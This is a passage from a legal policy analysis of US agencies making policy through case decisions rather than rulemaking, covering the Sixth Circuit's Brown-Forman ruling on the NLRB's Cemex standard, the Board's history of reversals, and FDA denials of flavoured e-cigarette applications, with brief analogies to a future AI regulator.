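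On the second question, the new standard had not changed what Cemex had to do. The Board had also said repeatedly that it wanted to discourage other employers from breaking the law before elections. The majority also noted that the Board's decision finished its *Gissel* analysis before it turned to the new standard. McKeague considered the standard's failure to help resolve the parties' dispute enough by itself to make it invalid.

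The Board replied that the new standard was a second, independent reason for its order against Cemex. McKeague thought that applying the standard to the company afterwards could not cure the Board's improper reason for creating it. He added that the Board may use its power in a case to undo the effects of a violation, but not to impose a remedy only to deter others. This part of the reasoning depends on the labor statute, so it would not apply directly to a licensing agency, whose main job is to prevent future harm.

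The opinion left the Board a way to repair its mistake. In a footnote, McKeague complained that in the distillery's case the Board had cited *Cemex* as precedent "and did nothing more", without explaining why its facts justified replacing *Gissel*. This suggests that the Board could have adopted the standard again, with reasons, in a case where it might affect the result.

### What the majority took from the Supreme Court

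McKeague presented his tests as the settled meaning of *Chenery II*, *Wyman-Gordon* and *Bell Aerospace*, but none of these decisions sets out the tests in that form, and he had to read each one rather generously.

In *Chenery II*, Justice Murphy defended an agency's freedom to deal with problems that "may arise in a case". From this, McKeague inferred that any new standard must meet a need of the particular case. The SEC's order would pass McKeague's second test, because the SEC had to approve or reject the plan and used its new principle to decide. But the order fits the first test badly, because the SEC had found no misconduct by Chenery's group and relied on its general experience of reorganisations. A court that insisted on a standard drawn from the facts of the case might well have thrown out the order that the Supreme Court upheld.

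The majority's best precedent is *Wyman-Gordon*, in which six justices condemned the *Excelsior* standard. But Justice Fortas stressed that the Board had not applied that standard to the parties in *Excelsior*, whereas the Board did apply its new standard to the parties in *Cemex*. McKeague also quoted Justice Black's remark that courts should not approve a "purported 'adjudication'" that was not part of deciding a case. Black thought that even *Excelsior* was a genuine adjudication, so he probably would not have objected to *Cemex*.

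Shahriari-Parsa argues that the distillery should have lost even if *Cemex* was invalid, because the Supreme Court enforced the order in *Wyman-Gordon* despite the flaw in *Excelsior*. Judge Andre Mathis made the same objection in dissent. McKeague answered that the Supreme Court had already approved the disclosure of voter lists, whereas no court had approved the *Cemex* standard.

The Sixth Circuit majority could have given a better answer. In *Wyman-Gordon*, six justices condemned *Excelsior*, and five denied that a direct order could stand on an invalid standard. A judge who accepts both views would refuse to enforce the order, as the Sixth Circuit did. Neither view is clearly binding, because both groups include dissenters, but Shahriari-Parsa goes too far in calling the result plainly inconsistent with Supreme Court authority.

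McKeague rightly stressed how little the Supreme Court had decided in *Bell Aerospace*. He compared the Board to a football team that may run or pass, but may not throw the ball forward once the runner has crossed the line of scrimmage. In other words, an agency that chooses adjudication must keep within its limits. Few lawyers would disagree, but the comparison does not help identify those limits.

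McKeague relied on Justice Powell's remark that a general standard for buyers would probably have no "more than marginal utility". He took this to mean that an agency should use adjudication for standards of marginal use. But Powell meant only that buyers' jobs varied too much for a general rule to help, and he set no limit on how useful a precedent could be. The *Ford Motor* panel had also misread the remark, as a comment on how hard it is for courts to separate rules from orders.

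### What Loper Bright changes

The majority also relied on *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. McKeague reasoned that courts must fix the boundaries of the power Congress has given an agency, including the procedural ones. If Congress wanted general policies to go through notice and comment, he thought, a court should not let the Board decide that adjudication is enough.

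Mathis replied in his Sixth Circuit dissent that the Board's freedom to choose had never depended on deference to its reading of an unclear provision. Congress gave the Board both powers, and *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect that grant. He quoted Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, who wrote that it would "blink reality" to think *Loper Bright* would end the Board's policymaking through cases.

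Mathis was right about this. Judges decide for themselves what the APA means by a rule and an order, and they did so before *Loper Bright* confirmed it, because courts did not defer to individual agencies about a statute that governs nearly all of them. If a statute allows either procedure, the agency has discretion to choose between them, and the Supreme Court said in *Bell Aerospace* that the agency's choice deserves great weight. *Loper Bright* did not overrule that decision. The majority may well have looked harder at what the Board had done because of *Loper Bright*, but neither of the two tests comes from that case.

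### The dissent

Mathis would have enforced the order. He thought the Board's decision against Cemex had all the normal features of an adjudication. The Board's general counsel, who acts as prosecutor, had asked for a new standard, and Cemex had argued against it. The Board gave its reasons at length, responded to a dissenting member and applied the new standard to the company. Even the dissenting member, who attacked the standard on many grounds, never suggested that the Board needed to issue a rule.

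He also argued that the Board had relied on the facts of the case as well as its experience. The law requires an agency to explain why it is abandoning a precedent, and that explanation will nearly always refer to earlier cases, because one dispute rarely shows that a policy has failed. If the Board had considered only what happened at Cemex, a court could have faulted it for changing national policy on too little evidence.

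The majority had described *Cemex* as a rigid formula. Mathis answered that the Board still considers the number and severity of the violations, how many workers they affected and how close the vote was. In June 2025 one of the Board's administrative law judges refused to issue a *Cemex* order because the violations were too isolated and minor. This partly weakens the majority's description, but the new standard still removed the question of whether a second election could be fair, which had mattered most in the middle group of *Gissel* cases.

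Deacon's more general reply to complaints about formulas is that an agency that states plainly what it will do next time gives people better notice than one that hides its intentions, and remains just as free to change its mind. If courts penalise orders for sounding like commands, agencies will write vaguer orders.

Mathis also noted that the Sixth Circuit had accepted a generally applicable Board standard in *Kindred Nursing* in 2013. McKeague distinguished that decision because the employer in that case had barely argued the point and the Board had been adjusting a standard to fit the case. Mathis observed that Brown-Forman's own argument took up only four pages across two briefs.

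He was less convincing on the older precedents. He wrote that in all three Supreme Court decisions the justices had upheld an agency's announcement of new principles in a case. That is right for *Chenery II* and a fair reading of *Bell Aerospace*, but in *Wyman-Gordon* the justices upheld only the later order. He also complained that the majority could not point to any case in which a court had struck down a policy on this ground. *Ford Motor* is such a case and *First Bancorporation* is close to one, but the majority cited neither. Citing *Ford Motor* might not have helped much, given how later judges treated it.

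Mathis had the stronger argument on fairness to the company. Brown-Forman could not claim to have relied on the old policy, because no policy had ever allowed it to raise pay to defeat a union. The Board had only made the consequences of an existing offence more severe.

### Side remarks and second grounds

Shahriari-Parsa's main criticism is that the majority's approach would rule out ordinary legal reasoning. He reads the majority as allowing an agency to announce a new standard only if the standard changes the outcome of the case. An agency could then no longer say which situations its decision does not cover, because such remarks, which lawyers call dicta, never affect the result. He notes that the Sixth Circuit itself used dicta when it observed that courts like to restate the limits on an agency's power even where the agency has respected them.

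The majority did not require a new standard to change the outcome, and it approved of *Alstate Maintenance*, a 2019 decision in which the Board had altered a standard without changing the result. Its reasons were that the facts had prompted the change and that the old standard was "insufficient". But Shahriari-Parsa shows that these reasons explain little. In *Alstate* the Board overruled a precedent about workers who complain in group meetings, although nobody in the case had complained in one and neither side had asked for the change. The old standard would have led to the same result, so it can only have been insufficient because the Board no longer found its reasoning persuasive. The Board thought the same of *Gissel*. If anything, *Cemex* looks more like a real adjudication, since the parties had argued about the standard.

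His warning about side remarks is still somewhat overstated. The majority refused to let the Board rest a later order entirely on the *Cemex* standard, but it did not stop the Board from expressing a view. Suppose an agency refuses a permit for a chemical plant near a school and adds that it would apply the same distance to hospitals. *Brown-Forman* would allow that remark, but when a hospital case arrived, the agency would have to justify the distance instead of just citing the earlier order. Courts similarly treat their own side remarks as useful but not binding. *Patel* is a good example of what can go wrong when an agency gives such a remark the force of law.

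The danger to alternative holdings is more serious. A court or agency often gives two reasons for a decision, either of which would be enough, and courts generally regard both as binding. Agencies have a particular reason to give two when they adopt a new standard, because a reviewing court that rejects the new standard can still uphold the order under the old one. McKeague said that the *Cemex* standard was not a real alternative ground, but that it would have been invalid even if it were, because the old standard already led to the right result and the new one could only deter others.

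On that reasoning, the Board's mistake was to apply *Gissel* at all. If it had ordered Cemex to bargain only under the new standard, that standard would have decided the dispute, and the majority's second objection would have been much weaker. *Brown-Forman* may therefore lead agencies to rest their orders on a new policy alone, without also relying on existing precedent. The company in the case would be no better off, and the public would still have no chance to comment.

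The majority was right to see a problem, however. When an agency adds a new standard to an order that the old standard already supports, the losing party has little to gain by attacking the new one alone. A court can uphold the order on the old ground without ever examining the new standard, and the agency may then cite the new standard as settled precedent in the next case. But the majority's tests are a poor way to solve this problem, because they require judges to work out why an agency adopted a standard. The Board lost partly because it was frank about its aims, and another agency could adopt the same policy while saying less about deterrence.

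Shahriari-Parsa prefers to test whether the agency applied the standard in the case, which spares courts from guessing at motives. He suggests courts could also require the agency to decide only questions the parties had argued. *Cemex* would pass both tests, while *Alstate* would fail the second. But an agency can easily meet these conditions by adding the new standard as a second ground for its decision.

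A better rule would build on McKeague's own footnote. An agency could announce a standard as a second ground for a decision, but the first time the standard might change a result, the agency would have to defend it again and answer the affected party's objections. That would give someone with a real stake a proper chance to contest the policy. The Board had not done this in the distillery case, so the Sixth Circuit could have sent the case back for that reason alone, without declaring the whole standard invalid.

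### After the ruling

Other courts have so far left the question open. On 21 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit avoided deciding whether the Board had needed a rule, and the D.C. Circuit did the same in *Red Rock* on 10 June. The full Sixth Circuit declined to review *Brown-Forman* on 23 June, which left the panel's decision in place. On 19 October the Supreme Court denied a petition from Cemex. The denial sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices approve of the standard or how the Board made it.

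The Sixth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But it can affect disputes elsewhere, because the labor statute lets an employer challenge a Board order in any circuit where it does business. A national company with a warehouse in Ohio could try to take a dispute about a plant in Texas to the Sixth Circuit.

The Board can keep its orders from depending on *Cemex* by making the findings that *Gissel* requires whenever the evidence supports them. It could also propose the *Cemex* standard as a rule. A future Board may face the same difficulty if it overrules *Cemex* in a case where the employer would have to bargain under either standard. The union could then quote *Brown-Forman* and argue that the Board had changed national policy without needing to.

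## The Labor Board's record of policymaking by case, and its critics

Section 6 of the National Labor Relations Act lets the Labor Board make any rules it needs to carry out the Act. According to *The Potential of Rulemaking by the NLRB* (Lubbers 2010), the Board had only four substantive rules after 75 years. Three say when the Board will take cases involving colleges, symphony orchestras and racetracks, and the fourth deals with hospitals. The Board made nearly all its other policy through cases, including its policies on buyers of unionized businesses, voter lists for union elections and strikers who have been replaced.

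### Why the Board prefers cases

The Board has to respond when a union asks for an election or a sacked worker files a charge, whether or not it has a policy ready. According to Lubbers, the Board has also argued that formal rules are so cumbersome to amend that the law could not "respond quickly and accurately to changing industrial practices". But its record on speed is poor, and the Seventh Circuit called it "the Rip Van Winkle of administrative agencies", according to Verdict's *Labor Board Wrongly Rejects Employee Access to Company Email for Organizational Purposes* (2020).

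David Shapiro, a Harvard law professor, suggested a less public-spirited motive in 1965. An agency can depart from its own precedent more easily than from its own regulation, so a new Board majority that dislikes a precedent needs only a suitable case and a reasoned opinion to overrule it.

A proposed rule also gives opponents time to organise. In 1995 the Board proposed a rule on when workers at one site of a larger company could bargain separately. Congress barred the Board from spending any of its 1996, 1997 or 1998 budget on a final version, and the Board abandoned the proposal. Congress would have found it harder to block a policy that first appeared in a decision.

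Phillips thinks the growing burden of rulemaking makes orders attractive, but this explains less of the Board's preference for them. The Board avoided rules long before the burden grew, and as an independent agency it did not have to do most of the economic analysis that presidents required of other agencies. That advantage has shrunk since February 2025, when an executive order extended White House review of important rules to independent agencies.

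Critics have faulted the Board for making so few rules since at least 1961, when Cornelius Peck published an article on its "atrophied" rulemaking powers. Lubbers reports that by 1991 another scholar could list nine articles that made this criticism and only one, by a law student, that defended the Board.

### Who gets heard

When an agency makes policy in a case, it relies on the evidence and arguments the parties choose to offer. ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, made this point in 1991 when it advised the Board to use rules more often. The parties are usually one employer, one union and the Board's own prosecutor, but the resulting policy may cover most private workplaces in the country.

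The Board can ask outsiders for briefs, as it did in *Excelsior*, but it doesn't have to. In December 2017 a new Republican majority overturned several precedents within a week without inviting briefs. One had set the standard for judging employers' workplace rules, such as rules requiring civility. The dissenting members complained that the majority had not properly explained what had changed since the Board adopted that standard. *The Trump NLRB's Administrative Law Problems*, a post on the labor law blog OnLabor, summarises their argument as "deficient process" leading to deficient reasoning.

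A defender of the Board could answer that employers' associations and union federations follow its docket closely and can afford good lawyers. Many of these groups would also comment on a proposed rule, so the Board probably misses fewer arguments than most agencies would if they made policy through individual cases. This defense is weaker for workers without a union, who make up most of the private workforce and often have nobody to speak for them. It would also be weaker for the public exposed to a dangerous AI model, because the public has no equivalent of a national union federation.

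### Facts about whole industries

A hearing can establish what one employer did, but it is a poor way to find out how thousands of other workplaces operate. Merton Bernstein discussed this problem in 1970, the year after *Wyman-Gordon*, and urged the Board to use rulemaking more often.

Congress had made the problem worse in 1947 by barring the Board from appointing staff for economic analysis. During the debate over President Truman's veto of the bill, Senator Kilgore of West Virginia said that he would as soon operate a mine without a mining engineer as set a wage scale without economists. Senator Ferguson of Michigan replied that without the ban, the Board might gather its own evidence "unbeknown to the union or the company" and decide cases on it. Ferguson's concern was reasonable for a dispute between two parties, but the ban also applies when the Board makes policy for the whole economy.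 Lubbers thought Congress would readily agree to repeal it.

The Board changed its policy on misleading campaign statements three times between 1977 and 1982. From 1962 it would set aside an election if one side had seriously misled the workers too late for the other to reply. The policy assumed that campaign statements change votes. In 1976 Getman, Goldberg and Herman published a study of more than 1,000 workers in 31 elections and found that most had voted as they intended before the campaign began. The Board cited the study when it dropped the policy in 1977. It restored the policy in 1978, after a change in membership, because the new majority did not think one study was enough. In 1982 the Board dropped it again.

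So good evidence can reach the Board through a case, but the Board had no economists to assess the study or commission a better one. The weight it gave the findings seems to have depended on who the members were. A rulemaking would have let other researchers challenge or support the study, though the members could still have disagreed about what it proved.

One advantage of case records is that lawyers can cross-examine witnesses about what happened. But these records work better for judging whether a supervisor threatened someone than for predicting how millions of workers will respond to a change in the law.

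### Standards that change with the majority

The Board has five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's approval. By tradition two seats go to each party and the chair comes from the president's party, though the Act has never required this balance. Gould (2015), in *Politics and the Effect on the National Labor Relations Board*, traces the pattern back to President Eisenhower, whose appointees showed that a change in membership could change policy. When President Kennedy's appointees changed policy again, critics said the Board was on a "seesaw". Gould, a former chairman of the Board, thinks the divisions became sharper in the 1980s.

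Samuel Estreicher, a law professor, called this "policy oscillation" in *Policy Oscillation at the Labor Board* (Estreicher 1984), a conference paper that became his better-known 1985 article. He joked that the Board was reversing itself once a week, but conceded that reversals were only a modest share of its decisions. He worried more that employers and unions would see the law as permanently in flux and conclude that litigation "may ultimately be rewarded".

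In 1982 the Board ruled against Milwaukee Spring, a manufacturer that wanted to move work from a unionised plant while its union contract was still in force. In 1984, after President Reagan had appointed new members, the Board reconsidered the case and ruled for the company.

The best-known count of reversals was published in 2016 by Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers, and the Coalition for a Democratic Workplace, an employers' lobby. They counted 91 precedents that the Board had overturned under President Obama, added up how long each had stood, and said the Board had upended 4,559 years of law. The total in years is close to meaningless, because one precedent from the 1940s adds as much to it as a dozen recent ones. The count of 91 is more useful, although the groups were campaigning against the decisions they counted. It works out at about eleven a year from a Board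 that decides hundreds of cases, which fits Estreicher's description of a modest share.

A count of overturned precedents also misses disagreement over how to apply the precedents that remain. Amy Semet studied this in 2016 using unfair labor practice decisions from the Clinton and George W. Bush years. She found that a panel's party make-up was related to which side won.

The Board's treatment of workers who lose their temper shows how a single standard can shift back and forth. The Act protects employees who act together over pay or conditions, but it does not specify how much they may swear while doing so. For decades the limit depended on the setting, and workers had more freedom on a picket line than in a meeting with managers.

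In July 2020 a Republican majority replaced these tests in *General Motors*, a case about a union representative who had sworn at managers. Under the new standard, the Board considered whether the employer would have punished the outburst even if the worker had not been engaged in protected activity. In May 2023 a Democratic majority restored the older tests in *Lion Elastomers II*. According to the NLRB's *Board Returns to Traditional Standards for Evaluating Employee Misconduct*, the 2020 standard had made it easier for employers to punish misconduct during protected activity. The Fifth Circuit threw out the 2023 decision in July 2024, and a new Republican majority abandoned it in September 2026. An employer that drafted a conduct policy in 2019 would have had to reconsider it at least three times in seven years.

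Reversals of this kind are partly legitimate. Congress wrote a vague statute and left political appointees to interpret it, so voters who elect a different president can reasonably expect some policies to change. But Baver writes in *Setting Labor Policy Prospectively* that frequent changes breed disrespect for the Board. They also make it harder for courts to believe the Board is applying expertise, since each majority claims the same expertise to support the opposite conclusion.

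### Standards that hide the policy

Courts usually review an agency's findings of fact more leniently than its policy choices. A Board majority that expects a court to object to a policy therefore has a reason to present it as a finding of fact. Shapiro called this kind of practice "hiding the ball", and Estreicher referred to "subterranean policymaking".

Joan Flynn argued in 1995 that the Board announces a flexible standard, such as one that considers all the circumstances, but then lets one or two factors decide almost every case (as explained in Hayes, 2002, *After "Hiding the Ball" Is Over*). She reviewed the Board's decisions on employers who stop recognising a union because they doubt that most workers still support it. The Board's stated standard let an employer rely on any objective evidence that created a reasonable doubt, but the Board rarely accepted circumstantial evidence, however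 much there was. The Supreme Court quoted her findings at length in *Allentown Mack* when it held that the Board must apply the standard it announces.

Her evidence of a gap is strong, but the motive is harder to prove. According to a study Hayes cites, appeals courts had reversed 280 Board decisions in seven years, so the Board had reason to be careful. But Board members might also use a vague standard because they agree on the result but not on the reasons, or because a standard has slowly become stricter without anyone intending it.

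Hayes thought *Allentown Mack* had made it risky for the Board to leave its policy choices unstated, because a court could then treat its conclusion as a finding of fact and reject it for lack of evidence. He therefore advised the Board to state its policies openly and defend them.

That was good advice in 2002, but following it has become riskier. In July 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit panel applied *Loper Bright* to reject a policy that protected unions from removal after a business changed owners, as Law360's *DC Circ. Says NLRB 'Successor Bar' Conflicts With Labor Law* reports. Frankness also hurt the Board in *Brown-Forman*, so a future majority may well decide that vague standards are safer.

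### The hospital rule

In 1987 the Board turned to rulemaking, as its critics had recommended, to decide which hospital employees should bargain together. It had struggled with that question for almost 15 years. Unions generally preferred small groups, called bargaining units, because they are easier to organise, while hospitals preferred a few large ones. The Board's decisions had become so subtle that neither side could easily predict the outcome of a case. The Board could not settle the question by precedent either, because the Ninth Circuit had held in a 1979 hospital dispute that the Board could announce a policy in a case but had to let later parties challenge it.

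The Board proposed a rule in July 1987 and held hearings in Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. It heard 144 witnesses, allowed limited cross-examination and received 315 written comments. According to ACUS, the Board held the hearings partly because it feared that written comments would contain only the kind of legal argument it already heard in cases. It published a revised proposal in 1988 and the final rule in April 1989. The rule created eight standard units for acute care hospitals, including one for doctors and one for registered nurses, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances.

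The American Hospital Association sued, arguing that the Board could not adopt a general rule because the Act requires it to decide the appropriate unit "in each case". A federal trial court blocked the rule, but the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision. In *American Hospital Association v. NLRB* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule, holding that the Board still had to resolve each dispute about a unit but could use a rule to do so.

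ACUS judged the experiment a success. The Board had gathered far more evidence than in its earlier hospital cases, and the result was much clearer. The rulemaking took less than two years, under half the average in the government study that Deacon cites. The litigation took about two more years. Lubbers thought the Board could normally go faster, because it would not need three sets of hearings or a second round of comments. The rule was still in force when he wrote, more than twenty years after the Board adopted it.

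The Board's years of deciding hospital cases also helped, because it had learned from them which groups of workers kept causing disputes. A new regulator writing its first rule on AI safety cases would have no such record.

The Board soon went back to making policy through cases. In 1992 it proposed a rule on workers who object to paying union dues for activities unrelated to bargaining, then withdrew it in 1996, saying that it could settle the remaining questions faster through cases. Some of those questions were still unsettled in August 2026, when the NLRB's general counsel wrote a memo criticising a precedent on what unions must tell such workers about the fees they would owe.

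### Rules that swing too

The hospital rule seemed to show that rulemaking would stop the Board's repeated policy reversals, but the joint-employer rules make that much less certain. They define when a company shares legal responsibility for workers whom another business employs, such as a franchisee's restaurant staff. A joint employer may have to bargain with those workers' union and may be liable for violations of their rights.

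In 2015 the Board's Democratic majority held in a case that a company could be a joint employer if it controlled workers indirectly or had a right to control them that it had never used. A Republican majority overruled that decision in December 2017, but the Board withdrew the new decision two months later because a member had a conflict of interest. The Board then turned to rulemaking, and its 2020 rule required substantial, direct and immediate control. In October 2023 a Democratic majority replaced that rule with one that again counted indirect and unused control.

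A federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule in March 2024, before it took effect. Wiessner (2026) reports in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* that President Trump's latest appointees have since revived the earlier rule.

Notice and comment did not slow the Democratic majority much, since the Board replaced the joint-employer rule only five months after it overruled *General Motors* in a case. Rulemaking made a bigger difference to how quickly opponents could get to court. Employers could immediately challenge the whole rule, and one judge could block it nationwide. Courts usually can't review a precedent until a losing party appeals, and a defeat for the Board in one circuit does not bind the others.

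Garden (2015), in *Toward Politically Stable NLRB Lawmaking*, had already questioned whether rules would produce stability, because the Board's recent attempts at rulemaking had been slow and had met trouble in both Congress and the courts. One set of rules, on how quickly elections take place, changed in 2014, 2019 and 2023. Pearce, a former Democratic chairman of the Board, and Jaret (2021) also rejected rulemaking as a solution to these policy swings in *Rulemaking Isn't The Answer To NLRB Policy Oscillation*.

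The hospital rule probably lasted because both parties could accept it once the Board had settled the question. Joint employment affects how franchise companies organise their business and how easily unions can reach their workers, so every new majority has reason to reopen the issue. Rulemaking makes the Board hear more people and answer their objections, which is valuable even if the policy later changes. But a policy's stability depends more on whether the next majority wants to keep it than on whether the Board adopted it by rulemaking.

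### Briefs, indexes and other partial substitutes

The Board can get some of the benefits of public comment without writing a rule. It sometimes publishes the questions it is considering in a case and invites anyone interested to file a brief. In 1991 ACUS described such invitations to take part in oral argument as uncommon, but the Board has since invited briefs in many of its major cases.

The Board twice invited briefs on whether employees may use their work email to discuss unions. It first did so in 2014, in *Purple Communications*, and then allowed such use by three votes to two. It invited briefs again in 2018 and overruled that decision in 2019, by three votes to one, in *Caesars Entertainment*. A Verdict article that Estreicher co-wrote cites the second decision as another example of policy oscillation. The invitations let outsiders comment but did not make the policy more stable.

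Briefs are also a weaker protection than comments because the Board chooses when to request them and which questions to ask, and it need not publish a proposed text first. However, an outsider's brief responds to a real dispute, and the parties can answer it.

ACUS gave more general advice in its Recommendation 2022-4, which covers precedential decisions at all federal agencies. It advised agencies to decide which of their decisions will count as precedent and explain this to the public. It also advised them to publish their precedents online, show which ones they have overruled, and consider inviting outside briefs or comments in important cases. These steps cost little and would help a company that cannot afford a specialist lawyer. But the advice is not binding, so an agency in a hurry can ignore it.

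ACUS's 1991 advice to the Board remains useful because it recommends rules for some issues and case decisions for others. ACUS suggested a rule when the Board needs data that the parties are unlikely to supply, when many people have relied on the old policy, or when a clear rule would avoid later litigation. It also accepted that the Board would, with good reason, continue to make policy through cases. The joint-employer question met several of those conditions for a rule, but a rule did not settle it.

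### The third vote

By custom, the Board overrules a precedent only if at least three members agree. This limits reversals mainly when seats are empty, because the president's party usually has three votes when all five seats are filled.

The Board has had empty seats for much of President Trump's second term. In 2025 he dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, leaving the Board with too few members to decide cases for nearly a year. It regained a quorum in January 2026 with two Republicans and one Democrat. The Republicans, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, had promised during their confirmation to keep the three-vote custom. In February the Board kept its long-standing approach to employers who refuse to bargain, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision, and Other Key Labor Developments* (2026). Meanwhile, the two Republicans used footnotes in their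 decisions to identify precedents they wanted to reconsider, according to Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026).

On 7 August the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm a group of more than 70 nominees, including a third Republican for the Board, James Macy, and its only Democrat, David Prouty, for a second term. Less than three weeks later the Board's general counsel listed 13 precedents she had asked or planned to ask the Board to revisit. Law360's *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift* notes that she did not order regional staff to send her cases raising these issues. *Cemex* is also among the precedents employers' advisers expect the Board to reconsider.

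The new majority overruled a precedent for the first time on 23 September, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. It abandoned the tests that *Lion Elastomers II* had restored for cases in which workers lose their temper. *A New NLRB Majority*, by Taft, a law firm that advises employers, had predicted that the *General Motors* standard would return. But the majority relied on procedural findings, so its view of the right standard remains uncertain, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*.

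The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the Board, in *Lion Elastomers II*, had gone beyond the task the court sent back to it and had not given the company a chance to argue against overruling *General Motors*. If a later majority can discard a precedent because the Board didn't hear from the parties before making the change, other precedents may be vulnerable too, including some that Republicans favour, such as *Alstate Maintenance*, where neither side had asked for the change.

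Future swings may also come faster. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission and struck down the law protecting commissioners from dismissal without cause. A nearly identical law covers the Labor Board, and Wilcox had asked the Court to hear her case. If courts strike down that law too, a new president could replace the Board's majority immediately instead of waiting for members' terms to end.

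## Approval schemes in which early decisions set the standard

The Labor Board mostly deals with things employers and unions have already done. A regulator of frontier AI would more often decide whether a company may release a product. The FDA makes that kind of decision about e-cigarettes, and it received most of the first applications before it had settled what evidence it wanted.

### E-cigarettes: applications before standards

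Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell any tobacco product that was not on the US market by 15 February 2007. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Officials must consider the effect on the whole population, including how many existing users would quit and how many non-users would start. Congress did not specify how large the benefit must be. It allowed the FDA to rely on well-controlled studies or other valid scientific evidence that the agency finds sufficient.

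E-cigarettes reached American shops in 2007, but the FDA did not bring them under the Act until 2016. That made almost every e-cigarette on sale illegal, so the agency delayed enforcement while companies applied. It tried to extend the application deadline to 2022, but a federal court set it at 9 September 2020. More than 500 companies applied for over 6.5 million products. The number of products is so high partly because each flavour and nicotine strength counts separately.

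Before the deadline, FDA officials published guidance, gave presentations and proposed a rule on what an application should contain. The Supreme Court, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), described the agency as "feeling its way toward a final stance". Officials recommended comparing a new product with others but let companies choose which ones, if they explained the choice. They said they did not require any specific study but warned that a review of published research was weaker evidence. They also urged companies to submit marketing plans showing how they would keep products away from minors, and the proposed rule described these plans as critical.

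The FDA began issuing denials in August 2021. The first covered 55,000 flavoured products from three companies, and the first wave covered about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants. Officials had concluded that flavours other than tobacco were drawing in teenagers. In survey data from 2016 and 2017, 93% of young users had started with a flavoured product, compared with 53% of users aged 25 or over. The FDA therefore wanted proof that a fruit or candy flavour helped adult smokers switch or cut down more than a tobacco flavour did. It would accept a randomised trial or a study that followed the same people over time, and it promised to consider other evidence if it was strong enough. Very few companies had such evidence, and the FDA did not read the marketing plans of those without it, "for the sake of efficiency".

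The FDA finished its rule on applications that October, after the first denials. Finishing it earlier would not have helped much, because the agency declined in the rule "to create a series of criteria" that every product must meet. The public could comment on what an application should contain, but not on the comparison that decided most of the cases.

### What the Supreme Court decided and left open

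Two companies that made flavored vaping liquids challenged the FDA's denial of their applications, arguing that the agency had told them to meet one standard and then judged them by another. The full Fifth Circuit (2024) agreed and criticized the FDA's "regulatory switcheroos". The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in April 2025.

Justice Alito treated the complaint as a claim that the FDA had changed its position without the explanation that administrative law requires. He accepted that officials had never explicitly told companies to compare their flavours with tobacco flavour, but found that requiring this contradicted no commitment the FDA had made. The requirement followed naturally from the FDA's earlier emphasis on comparisons and on the appeal of flavours to young people. The companies had tried to compare flavours in their applications, which suggested that they had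 understood what was expected. They also could not claim to have relied on a long-standing policy, because they were among the first applicants the FDA had judged.

This reasoning gives agencies an awkward incentive to commit to little in early guidance, because that makes it harder for an applicant to show that the agency later changed course. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion but took a kinder view of the FDA, writing that it had reasonably left companies some flexibility about evidence.

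The companies also suspected that the FDA had applied a secret standard. In an internal memo of July 2021, officials had called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw" that would probably lead to denial. The agency replaced it with a softer memo on 17 August and withdrew that one eight days later. The FDA told the Supreme Court that it had used neither memo. The justices presumed that officials had acted properly because the companies lacked strong evidence of bad faith, which few applicants will have.

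The companies argued only in passing that the FDA should have used notice and comment. The justices had not agreed to hear that issue and had little briefing on it, so Alito wrote that the Court did "not reach that question". But he also wrote that the FDA had "discretion to work out the meaning" of the Act's comparative standard while evaluating applications. He added that a contrary rule would be in tension with *Chenery II*.

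The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) reads this passage as confirming that the FDA may develop its standards as it goes. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against such practices, emphasises in *Regulation by Adjudication* that the Court left the larger issue open. Both readings have merit. Alito's remark explains why the FDA did not have to publish detailed guidance first, but he did not say whether applying a requirement to every flavoured product still counts as deciding individual cases.

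The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit on a narrower issue. The FDA no longer contested that it had been wrong to ignore the marketing plans, but argued that the mistake was harmless because it had since rejected similar plans from other companies. The Fifth Circuit had treated an error as harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result anyway. The Supreme Court found that test too strict and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider. It formally issued its judgment on 5 May 2025. Other companies raised the rulemaking question again in their own cases.

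### Two appeals courts, nine days apart

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the FDA in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. Drip More, which sold candy-flavoured liquids, pointed out that the agency had refused more than 99% of applications for flavours other than tobacco. Its lawyer told the judges that applicants had submitted comparative evidence in ten cases and that the FDA had approved the product in every one. Judge Huie (2026) answered that near-uniform results do not necessarily turn orders into a rule. The denial took effect at once and applied only to Drip More. Congress had said that the FDA "may" set product standards by rule, but elsewhere in the Act that it "shall" issue regulations.

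Nine days later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), which consolidated seven cases. The companies could not rely on the tobacco statute's own rulemaking procedure, which covers product standards. Another panel of the same court had held in June that the comparison requirement was "a balancing test, not a ban", as the FDA Law Blog reported, and so was not a product standard. But Judge Jerry Smith held that the APA required notice and comment, reasoning that the comparison requirement covered an open-ended class of applicants, left staff no real discretion, and came from internal policymaking rather than any particular case.

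His last reason is the strongest. NicQuid applied in 2020 to sell several flavours, including menthol, which the FDA had said it would address separately. In October 2022, two internal memos recorded officials' decision to require the same comparison for menthol. NicQuid's applications were still pending, but the company learned of the requirement only when the FDA refused them in May 2024, so it had no chance to supply the missing study. In *Excelsior*, the Labor Board had at least heard from outside groups and published its reasons before applying its new requirement to Wyman-Gordon.

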